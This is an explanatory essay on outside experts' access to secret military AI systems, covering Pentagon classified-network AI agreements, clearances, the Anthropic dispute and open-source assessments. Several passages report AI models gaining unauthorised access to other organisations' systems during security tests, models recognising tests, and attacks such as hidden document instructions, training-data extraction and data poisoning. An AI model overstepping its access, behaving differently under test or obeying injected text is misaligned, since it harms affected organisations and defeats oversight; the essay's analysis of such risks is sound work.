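# Independent outside experts and access to secret military AI systems

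## What does it mean to let outside experts into a secret military AI system?

Armed forces have begun to run commercial AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, on the closed computer networks that hold their secrets. They do this through tech-military partnerships, agreements in which a technology company supplies models, software or staff for use in intelligence, planning and sometimes targeting. An outside expert is a person with relevant technical knowledge who works neither for the defence ministry nor for a company supplying it. Outside experts routinely test the public versions of AI models but rarely get access to the military versions.

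Governments could give some outside experts access to secret military AI systems. The question is whether academics, security practitioners and system designers with no stake in the companies involved can have that access and still independently judge the partnerships between those companies and governments. Most of the evidence comes from the United States and the United Kingdom, and the largest current case is American.

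### What the Pentagon is buying

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, sell access to their own models. Reflection is a startup that builds open models, NVIDIA makes chips, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are there mainly for their cloud computing. Anthropic is not on the list because it had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on how its AI could be used, although its model Claude was already running on classified networks.

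The published terms contain little detail. The companies will deploy their systems "for lawful operational use" on networks that the Pentagon labels Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7, which are security grades for cloud computing. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The Pentagon gave no start dates or prices. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still finalizing the details, so some of the agreements the Pentagon announced in May had not yet been signed.

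The wording on lawful use follows a memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published on 9 January 2026. Under the memo, quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office, the department would contract only with AI companies that offered their models for "any lawful use". OpenAI published some of the language from its own classified-network deal, which it had reached in February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits use for "all lawful purposes", with restrictions on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The company also said that the models would run only in the cloud and that OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government use them.

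GenAI.mil, the chatbot portal that more than 1.3 million Pentagon staff had used by May, is separate from the secret networks. It handles sensitive but unclassified work at Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Experts can therefore learn little from GenAI.mil about how the same companies' models behave on the secret networks.

### Contract, model, software, use

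"Assessing military AI" can mean four quite different jobs, and the secrecy around each is different.

The contract sets what the armed forces may do with the system, what testing must happen, and what the company can refuse. Contracts tend to be only partly public, with much of the text blacked out. After a freedom-of-information lawsuit, the Pentagon released more than 400 pages on the prototype deals, each worth up to $200 million, that it had signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that the government withheld descriptions of later additions to the work, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. In OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, which covers the classified networks, all the text under the heading "System Oversight" is blacked out.

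Even the released text can be hard to rely on. One document described "OpenAI Mission Models", built for national security work, with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely refuse a request. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI said that it had rejected the phrase and that the document was a draft. Neither side produced the final text, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains the phrase.

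The next kind of access is to the model itself. Anyone can test the commercial version, but the military version may have different training and filters, and may refuse different requests. OpenAI says that it will not supply models with the guardrails off, but an outsider would need to query the deployed model to check. There is also a good reason to keep some military models secret, because a user with the right prompts may be able to extract the contents of confidential files from a model trained on them. Fortune (2026) described this problem for both company and government secrets. If the armed forces train a model on secret documents, they have to guard the model as they guard the documents.

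Soldiers usually use AI models through military software. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir for battlefield awareness and target recognition. The software determines which data reach the model, how its answer appears on the screen and whether a person has to confirm the next step. A model with a modest error rate could still mislead an analyst if the display left out how uncertain the answer was. The public has seen screenshots of Maven, which a Pentagon official presented at a Palantir event in March 2026, but not its working configuration, which changes. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said in September that all the Maven work had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier. A reviewer who had examined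 Maven when it used Anthropic's Claude would have to redo much of the work.

Use in operations is usually the most secret of the four. To judge it, an expert would want to know what users asked, what the system answered, what the commander then did and who was hurt. Even the suppliers may not know how their systems were used. The Intercept reports that when Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. In the week of the May announcement, hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because harmful uses could happen without their knowledge, the Miami Herald reported.

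### Who could do the assessing

Three groups of outsiders have something to offer, and their knowledge overlaps less than the word "expert" suggests.

Academics know how many cases a fair test needs, what to compare the results with, and how people change their behaviour when a machine advises them. Some also study the law or the conduct of war. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies the effects of big data and machine learning on military conflict, read the released contracts for The Intercept and pointed out how closely company engineers would work with the Pentagon on surveillance and targeting. A benchmark score would not provide that kind of judgement about the partnership.

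Security practitioners attack systems for a living, usually with the owner's permission. They look for instructions hidden in a document that the model will read, ways to extract secrets from the model, and weak points in the network around it. System designers, including the safety engineers who analyse aircraft or power stations, study how a whole system can fail when each part seems to work. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, is one of them. In the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf said that testing and risk assessment typically take far longer than the schedules of the four 2025 contracts seemed to allow.

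Anne Neuberger, the first chief risk officer of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, described a knowledge gap between AI companies and government officials in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026). The companies lack secret intelligence about threats and a grasp of military principles such as proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. Officials lack the technical knowledge to recognise peculiar AI failures, such as a model that shifts its answers to please the user. Neuberger proposed a closer partnership between the government and the companies. But a professor or penetration tester who has never seen secret material has the same gaps in knowledge as the companies, and will need a briefing on the mission before a test result means much.

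### Why a clearance opens no particular file

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) defines the American levels by the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. A leak of confidential information could damage national security, a leak of secret information could cause serious damage, and a leak of top secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. The United Kingdom's levels are official, secret and top secret, and official includes routine government business.

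Getting a security clearance takes time and brings lasting duties, but an expert needs more than a clearance to see secret information. The American rules on access, in the text that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) keeps online, require a favourable decision after a background investigation, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a demonstrated need to know. Under the need-to-know rule, an official decides which specific information a cleared person needs for an assigned task, and the person may see only that information.

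US agencies can waive the need-to-know rule for historical researchers, former presidents and vice-presidents, and some former senior officials, according to The IT Law Wiki. These exceptions do not cover people who test technology, so even a well-informed interest in a system is not enough to get access. An outside assessor needs a sponsor, the government body that requests the clearance, sets the task and usually pays for the work.

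A special access programme protects a particular class of secrets more strictly than the normal rules for their classification level require. People need separate approval to enter, so two people with the same top secret clearance may have quite different access to the same project, and one of them may not know that the programme exists. Intelligence agencies use a similar system of compartments to protect their sources and methods.

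Outside experts would have to work in a secure facility, a place the government has approved for storing, reading and discussing classified material. Entry is controlled, and personal phones and laptops are usually banned. Classified material may not leave the controlling agency's premises without permission. These rules are a practical obstacle as well as a legal one for someone who wants to test an AI model, because researchers normally work with their own scripts and data on their own machines. On a classified network, they would need approval to bring their tools in and again to take the results out.

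Suppose the Pentagon clears a computer scientist to top secret and asks them to estimate how often a model misreads intelligence reports. The scientist gets a terminal in a secure facility and a set of reports. The task doesn't entitle the scientist to access the records of any strike the model contributed to, the special access programme that supplied half the reports, or the contract, each of which would require a separate decision.

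### The companies' own secrets

Commercial confidentiality is a second barrier, which a security clearance does not remove. A clearance records the government's judgment of the expert, but it gives the expert no right to a company's property, which may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), training data, safety filters and prices.

The government may have no such right either. The Pentagon now prefers to buy software through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the standard contracting regulations. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* explains that everything in these agreements is negotiable, including intellectual property and data rights. The deals do not appear in USA Spending, the usual public database of government contracts, and the annual list that goes to Congress is not public. OpenAI says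 that it retains "full discretion" over the safety filters around its models and runs them itself. Unless the contract already obliges OpenAI to cooperate, an expert whom the Pentagon sends to examine those filters would still need the company's consent, and the company could attach conditions to it.

### Independent of whom?

An expert can be independent of the companies, independent of the ministry, and free to speak. People often mean only the first.

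Experts are independent of the companies if they have no job, shares, consulting fees or other financial stake in the businesses under review. OpenAI's promise of "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" puts skilled people close to the system, but those people work for OpenAI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, finds that industry leaders are taking a larger role in testing and overseeing technologies in which they have a financial stake.

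A government scientist may own no shares in technology companies and still answer to the department that wants the system to work. Independence from the ministry depends partly on who employs the expert and, for outside experts, also on who sponsors them. The sponsor chooses the question, pays the fee, and can decline to renew the access of an expert who proves difficult.

Freedom to speak is the hardest to keep. Anyone who accepts secret access signs a non-disclosure agreement and may also have to submit relevant writing to the government before publishing it, which is called pre-publication review. An expert could reach an honest verdict, put it in a classified report and be unable to tell Parliament, Congress or a colleague what it was. The report might still do good if the right official read it and acted. Goodfriend and Khlaaf could say what they liked about the released contracts, but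 the pages on oversight and testing were blacked out.

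## Why involve experts who do not work for the companies?

The argument for involving outside experts starts with the incentives of the people who can already read the blacked-out pages, most of whom work for the companies that sell the systems or the department that buys them. A company earns more if its model passes the tests. The officials buying the model have promised to move fast, and finding a serious fault would delay them. With an ordinary product, customers, journalists and rival firms would eventually find what both had missed, but they cannot examine a secret one. A fault that is awkward for both seller and buyer can therefore remain until the system fails in use, even if nobody lies.

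American evidence supports each of these steps. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a Brennan Center report, found that the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, and that the Army's 2025 agreement with Palantir, which includes Maven licences, is worth up to $10 billion. In November 2025 the Pentagon began overhauling its purchasing, telling officials to "accept more risk" for the sake of speed. The military's lists of its AI projects are secret. A 2024 presidential memorandum tells agencies to keep an inventory of their high-impact uses of AI, but does not require them to show it to Congress.

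This argument shows that insiders have reasons to miss or play down faults, but not that outsiders would find more. Some outsiders have investments in defence companies, so they have conflicts of interest too.

### Companies that forecast their own risks

The prototype contracts of July 2025 gave the companies a large role in judging their own products. The Intercept found that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" for the Pentagon, in which they would predict the dangers of their own future models. They also agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy and join it in tabletop exercises (simulated crises). Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI".

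The Pentagon's reason, stated in the contracts, was to avoid "strategic surprise" from the next generation of models. That is sensible up to a point, because only OpenAI knows what it will release next year, and the Pentagon is better off asking than not asking.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the arrangement. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' computer networks during testing, and Khlaaf doubted that firms with that record should help design the guardrails. Khlaaf also said that AI companies' forecasts had little evidence behind them and tended to emphasise risks that suit the companies, such as an arms race or a speculative threat to human existence. A company that talks about an arms race is also making a case for buying its product. Khlaaf considered it a plain conflict of interest to ask companies to report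 the risks of what they sell, and thought the public would do better to rely on independent assessment.

The companies have a conflict of interest whatever their forecasts contain. The claim that the forecasts are skewed is harder to check because the Pentagon has not published the ones it received. It matters more whether anyone without a stake reviews them. The Intercept found an oversight section only in OpenAI's contract for the classified networks, and that section was blacked out. It found none in the documents on Google and xAI, but the government had not yet released those companies' equivalent contracts.

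### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

A buyer can make up for a biased seller by doing its own testing. The Pentagon has the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation for major weapons, which Congress created in 1983 after a run of scandals, including the malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam. The director reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational testing assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat, and that a weapon may meet its technical specifications without being useful there.

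On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian posts and 15 military ones and ended its contractor support. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) justified the cuts by citing an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to the troops. Hegseth expected to save more than $300 million a year.

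The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on the results in June 2026. Members of both armed services committees set out the findings in a letter to Hegseth (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The Pentagon office had been cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, and it oversaw 173 programmes, down from 265. Some of the remaining staff told the auditors that they now covered areas of warfare in which they had no expertise. The staff also had less access to secure facilities, which made classified work harder to oversee. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had taken all the office's unclassified annual reports off its website.

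Former senior defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* said the cuts could get weapons into service faster, though at the risk of losing independent oversight. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for a loss of Western deterrence against China. If the office was duplicating work, some of the cuts would have done little harm. But the lawmakers wrote that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had not given any justification for the reorganisation or produced the analysis of its effects that Congress had required.

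The Pentagon was relying on sellers' word well before Hegseth arrived. Toh and Ayoub report that in 2021 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, asked suppliers to fill in worksheets on how they tested their systems and prevented tampering. A year later the unit reviewed the results and found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information, and sometimes even basic details of how their algorithms worked. The reviewers concluded that the department lacked the people and tools to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". In 2025 the unit removed the guidelines behind the worksheets from its website.

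### The Anthropic dispute

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is a useful test because the seller and the buyer each accused the other of being unfit to set limits on how the AI is used. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always barred two uses of Claude, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and within days Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a supplier out of sensitive government systems.

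The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, argued in a four-page memo that Anthropic could disable or alter the model in the middle of an operation, and that the armed forces would depend on a "black box" run by a hostile company. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product.

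Anthropic said Claude could not yet do these jobs safely. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the model was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that Congress had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. He accepted that the government makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic then sued, arguing that the designation punished it for its views.

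Two courts have reached opposite results under two different statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Unrebutted evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down Claude once the military had installed it. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one, holding that Hegseth should be the one to balance the risks of a new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the exclusion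 remains in force for now. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

Neither party looks like a neutral judge. On 24 February Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and made two incompatible threats against Anthropic, to ban it as a risk or to compel it to keep supplying the Pentagon as a company essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. These actions do not look like the result of a settled technical judgement that the product was dangerous. Anthropic was judging its own model by its own tests, and it told the Pentagon that dropping the limits would contradict its founding purpose. It may well have been right about Claude's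 reliability, but it had too much invested in its position to be the one to settle the question.

An outside engineer with access to the installation could probably have settled the claim about the back door before the designation, instead of leaving it to months of litigation. Experts could also test how reliably Claude chooses targets. Whether the government should watch its own citizens on a large scale, where the law allows it, is a political question that testing cannot answer. Plummer, in *A policy gap is threatening the Pentagon’s AI innovation pipeline*, argues that Congress should have the Pentagon set clear rules, because without them agencies and companies must interpret the limits themselves.

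Khlaaf doubts that companies will admit their products' limits to customers, but Anthropic did. It told a customer that its product was not good enough for a use the customer wanted to keep as an option, and then lost that customer. In its petition for a rehearing, which Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises, Anthropic argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Other suppliers have presumably noticed the dispute, which gives them one more reason to understate risks in their forecasts.

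### What each kind of expert would catch

An academic would want to know where the test data came from. Toh and Ayoub point out that image-recognition models can be nearly perfect on high-quality footage but make more mistakes when the picture is grainy, obscured or badly lit. A supplier could honestly report an excellent score from clear daytime video, and the same model could misidentify a lorry at dusk. Someone who designs experiments would ask for results broken down by image quality before trusting the overall score.

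A security practitioner would ask who can change the system's behaviour after it has passed its tests. In July 2025 xAI's public model, Grok, praised Hitler after the company edited its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each user's question. Khlaaf, quoted by the AI Now Institute, took this as evidence that companies or adversaries can nudge a model towards a particular view. Freezing the model would not prevent such edits, because the instructions are separate from the model. On a classified network, the practitioner would find out who can edit the system prompt and whether anyone would notice a change.

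System designers look at how parts work together. During an exercise off California, the US Navy struggled to steer and coordinate drone boats built by BlackSea Technologies and equipped with Anduril's autonomy software. The problem was getting the two companies' software to work together, and the Navy halted the exercise for safety reasons. Anduril said that it later fixed the problem. Testing each company's product alone could easily have missed it. But the Navy found this fault in its own exercise, so the episode supports realistic testing more than it supports involving outside experts.

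### Do outsiders know enough?

Professors often do not know what happens in an operations room, as officers might point out, and one who tests a targeting aid without knowing how long an analyst has to check each answer may measure the wrong thing. But outsiders have long worked alongside people who do know. Until the 2025 cuts, the test office drew on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When Hegseth ended contractor support, the office's staff lost access to those data for about two months, and they told the GAO's auditors that this hampered their oversight. The office's own staff also now oversee kinds of warfare they do not know, so outsiders are no longer the only ones who lack operational knowledge.

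Company engineers are a harder case because they know the model best. They trained it and have watched it fail, and an outsider with a few weeks' access will not catch up. Under OpenAI's contract, its engineers can also work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, so they may come to know the mission as well.

People who know about a fault don't always report it, though, as the half-empty worksheets showed. The engineers can also lack information. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the military gives Claude or the risk scores that a monitor attaches to them. The court also found that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers, not Anthropic, run the final tests on each new version of Claude before the military uses it. These tests are a check on Anthropic, and the argument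 for outside experts has to take them into account. But a cloud provider that hosts the model has a business interest in the result, and the Pentagon is the buyer. It is therefore sensible to question the engineers closely but have someone else write the final assessment.

### What inspectors general and legislators already do

An inspector general audits a government department from within and has some independence from its leaders. The Pentagon's inspector general has caught serious failures in technology programmes. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for augmented-reality headsets. The inspector general's audit the next year found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable wearing them in battle. In 2023 Congressman Robert Wittman disclosed at a hearing that most of the soldiers who tried the headset had reported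 at least one physical impairment. The Army had spent about $1.5 billion by then. These problems were exposed without the help of outside academics, which is the best evidence that existing bodies can do this oversight themselves.

The headset's problem was comparatively easy to detect because soldiers could say that it made them feel ill. If an AI model misreads one intelligence report in fifty, its users may never notice. An auditor can establish that nobody measured the error rate, but someone still has to design the measurement and judge whether the error rate is tolerable for the task.

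Legislators can demand answers but often do not get them. After the 2025 cuts, Congress passed a law requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the test office to do its duties. The lawmakers who wrote to Hegseth in August 2026 said the department was not meeting this requirement. They also asked how oversight would be affected, since the law does not specifically list classified programmes among those the office must cover. Outside experts could supply the technical judgement that both bodies are short of, without replacing either. An expert who worked for an inspector general or a congressional committee would not depend on the people buying the system for their job.

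### Does taking part lend approval?

Some academics think that their colleagues should have nothing to do with military AI. In 2018 Lucy Suchman, Lilly Irani and Peter Asaro wrote an open letter urging Google to leave Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind today's Maven system, and hundreds of academics signed it. They warned that software that picked out objects in drone footage could become the basis for autonomous weapons, even if human analysts still checked its output at the time. On this view, small technical steps that each look acceptable add up to something that nobody openly agreed to.

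Outside experts could reassure the public about a military AI system even when their findings are secret. A ministry can announce that independent experts have examined its system, and the public has no way to learn what they found. Sophia Goodfriend's reading of the contracts gives this concern some support. She told The Intercept that AI companies had gone on proclaiming "firm red lines" on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build autonomous systems for the military. If a company's published principles can reassure the public while such work continues, an expert's name could do the same. An expert who corrects a targeting tool's mistakes may spare some civilians but also make it easier for the armed forces to use the tool more often. And by agreeing to test whether a system works, the expert leaves aside whether it should exist.

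Refusal has sometimes worked. In 2018, more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with an arms manufacturer. They called it off within days, after the university's president promised that KAIST would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. But KAIST depended on the goodwill of other researchers, while the Pentagon has shown no comparable need for outside reviewers and could replace even a major supplier quickly. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* that OpenAI announced its own deal hours after publicly backing Anthropic's stand. If the academics most worried about military AI all refuse to take part, less concerned people will probably do the reviewing.

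The academics who refuse to take part have one strong piece of evidence in the Anthropic case. Because the company refused and went to court, the public now knows that a four-page memo contained the government's whole rationale, and that Anthropic's limits on military use were promises it had no technical means to enforce. A reviewer bound by a non-disclosure agreement might have learned the same things and been unable to repeat them. Whether taking part lends approval therefore depends heavily on the terms. An expert who must stay silent lends the partnership much more approval than one who may publish at least what they examined and what they were refused, and who can resign and say why, as the computer scientist David Parnas did over American missile defence in 1985. If the sponsor will not agree to those terms in advance, the academics who refuse have the better argument.

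## How much can outsiders judge without a security clearance?

An expert who never accepts secret access spends no time getting a clearance, signs no non-disclosure agreement and can publish every finding. Public evidence is enough to answer some questions about military systems. In the United States, for example, a group of physicists once used only open literature to find a serious flaw in a planned missile defence. It is much harder to work out from public evidence how an AI model performs in a particular headquarters.

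### What is already public

Contracts that a government releases after a records request show what each side promised. Outsiders learned from the American contracts from July 2025 that AI companies forecast the risks of their own products for the Pentagon. But a contract can't show whether the promised tests took place or how the system performed.

Budget papers and spending records show how much money is at stake and how firmly a department has committed itself, but not how often the software is wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists looked at nine AI firms with Pentagon links and found more than $5.8 billion earmarked for their defence work in the last fiscal year. Their spending on defence lobbying had grown from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. The Pentagon has also made Palantir's Maven platform a "program of record", which brings long-term funding. An expert can fairly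 conclude that Maven is no longer an experiment and that admitting a serious fault in it would be expensive.

Company safety reports give outsiders a closer look at the technology. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on a series of claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It also lists ways the case could fail, such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. An outsider can check whether the claims support the conclusion, but the company chooses the evidence and removes some of it before publication.

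Outsiders can also test the public version of a model. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and drew on its own measurements of the software tasks Claude could complete. Bad results are more useful than good ones for judging a military version. If the public model obeys instructions hidden in a document, the armed forces have reason to look for the same weakness in theirs, but a military version with different training could still fail a test that the public model passes.

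Investigations of incidents show how a model behaved when something went wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth until August 2026, when it was assembling transcripts to share with METR, so the prospect of an outside reader evidently helped. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. But the public can learn from such an investigation only if somebody publishes it, and armed forces have stronger reasons than a software company to keep their failures secret.

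### An assessment from open sources

*Mind the Gap* (2024) assessed the military use of commercial AI using only open sources. Khlaaf wrote it with Sarah Myers West, also of the AI Now Institute, and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging organisation Signal. They argued that American policy focused on the wrong danger. Officials worried that AI might help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, so a 2023 presidential order made companies report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Almost no model was that large at the time, so the order did not cover existing military uses, which were mostly in intelligence, surveillance and the selection of targets, where mistakes could already kill civilians.

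The first of the argument's two remaining parts concerns personal data. Companies train commercial models on large amounts of it, and attackers can recover some of the training data by querying a model. A hostile state could therefore use a commercial model to find and track people. Removing the data afterwards doesn't reliably help, because some methods for making a model "unlearn" a person's data make that data easier to reconstruct.

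The other part concerns sabotage. Armed forces normally require a record of every component and who handled it. Nobody has such a record for a model trained on much of the web and then adjusted using ratings from a large workforce. An attacker could plant poisoned text on web pages that a company will later collect, or deliberately give misleading ratings. Khlaaf and colleagues concluded that armed forces might have to keep their AI systems entirely separate from commercial models. They wanted governments to examine whether purpose-built military models would work better, but warned that these could also be inaccurate and leak data.

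The strongest evidence for these claims comes from published attacks, in which researchers extracted training data and model parameters using only a model's ordinary outputs. The US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, also said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases". The evidence about actual military use is weaker because it comes from press reports and advertising. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised software that would write targeting reports from public information, and Scale AI offered US Special Operations Command an "AI ammo-factory". Such marketing shows what companies hoped to sell, but not what any unit used.

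The paper's examples of harm come from Gaza, where the Israeli military used systems called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy to help select targets. The paper acknowledges that these were not foundation models, the general-purpose kind behind ChatGPT. They illustrate what can happen when an army acts on error-prone predictions about people, but they can't be used to estimate how often a language model would make the same mistakes. The paper also cites a study in which off-the-shelf models often escalated simulated conflicts, but that study included no officers who could reject a bad suggestion.

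Khlaaf and colleagues could not observe a commercial model at work in a targeting unit or measure whether training on military data had made it more accurate. They also could not test whether the published attacks would succeed on a closed network, where an enemy cannot simply type in queries. They could partly answer this second question, because the commercial model underneath a military one is publicly available, and attacks developed on one model often work on another. An enemy could practise on the public version and then hide the attack in a document that the military system was likely to read. Such an attack is plausible enough to worry about, but outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon's defences would catch it.

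In 2024, the paper had to infer American plans from sales pitches. The Pentagon now announces its agreements, and some of the contracts are public. It has also put commercial models on its secret networks, which the paper advised against. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, so the paper's argument about that order is mostly of historical interest. Its claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data looks much weaker now that AI companies use their models to speed up original research. The California case established that Anthropic cannot alter an installed copy of Claude, which rules out one kind of tampering after delivery, but not poisoned data that entered the model during training.

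### When public physics was enough

In July 2003 the American Physical Society (APS), the main professional society for physicists in the United States, released a study of boost-phase missile defence. This kind of defence aims to hit an intercontinental missile in the first few minutes of flight, while its rocket is still burning and before it can release decoys. The Bush administration had a $600 million programme to develop it. Barton, Falcone and colleagues (2004) wrote in the final version of the study, *Report of the American Physical Society Study Group on Boost-Phase Intercept Systems*, that they had based their assessments "solely" on open literature. They added their own calculations of how rockets, sensors and laser beams behave.

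The main problem was the short time available to intercept a missile. A solid-propellant missile burns for about 180 seconds, and good sensors need at least 45 to 65 seconds to detect it and determine its direction well enough to fire. The interceptor may also have to hit it as early as 40 seconds before burnout, because by then the warhead could be moving fast enough to reach the United States. That can leave only 75 to 95 seconds to decide whether to fire and for the interceptor to reach the missile. Even if an interceptor could fly at 10 kilometres a second from the moment of launch, it would cover only 750 to 950 kilometres in that time.

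Barton and colleagues therefore concluded that defending the whole country against solid-propellant missiles was unlikely to be practical, wherever the interceptors were based. Defending it against slower-burning liquid-propellant missiles might be feasible, but would require much faster and larger interceptors than those usually proposed. Putting the interceptors in orbit would remove the geographical limits, but stopping a single missile would take a thousand or more of them, and the United States would have to increase its rate of space launches at least five- to tenfold.

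The physicists could reach a firm conclusion without secret data because they made assumptions that favoured the defence. For example, they left out delays in passing on information and most of the uncertainty about where the missile was going. If a system fails under generous assumptions, secret details about real delays will usually make its performance look worse. This reasoning is less useful when the answer is favourable. The physicists could say that defence against liquid-propellant missiles "may be technically feasible", but not that the Pentagon's system would work, and they did not study command and control.

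The twelve authors included people from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and RAND, a research organisation that does a lot of work for the Pentagon. Three private foundations and the APS funded the study, and a separate committee of physicists reviewed it. Public evidence was enough, but it probably helped that some of the people reading it had inside knowledge of the field.

The effect of the 2003 study is harder to judge, and the evidence here doesn't prove that it changed a decision. Members of the group had briefed Missile Defense Agency officials in private, and Frederick Lamb, one of the group's chairs, expected the officials to be concerned, according to Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense*. The APS had told the group to take no position on whether to deploy the system, so the 396-page report made no recommendations (Physics Today's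 *Boost Intercept Study Completed* (2003)). The report did give critics of the programme solid evidence. The Arms Control Association cited it as a reason to doubt the Pentagon's plan to rely on boost-phase weapons to deal with decoys. Nearly two decades later, a new study again found problems with boost-phase weapons, which were still only "potential" systems, according to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022).

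AI experts have no figure comparable to a missile's burn time to work from. No physical law sets a minimum for how often a language model will misread an intelligence report, so outsiders can't learn much by making generous assumptions about the system. Someone has to test it or read the records of people who have.

### What METR saw in Anthropic's private report

A recent review of a company's confidential report shows how much such records can matter. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted version of its risk report, which concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could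 have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

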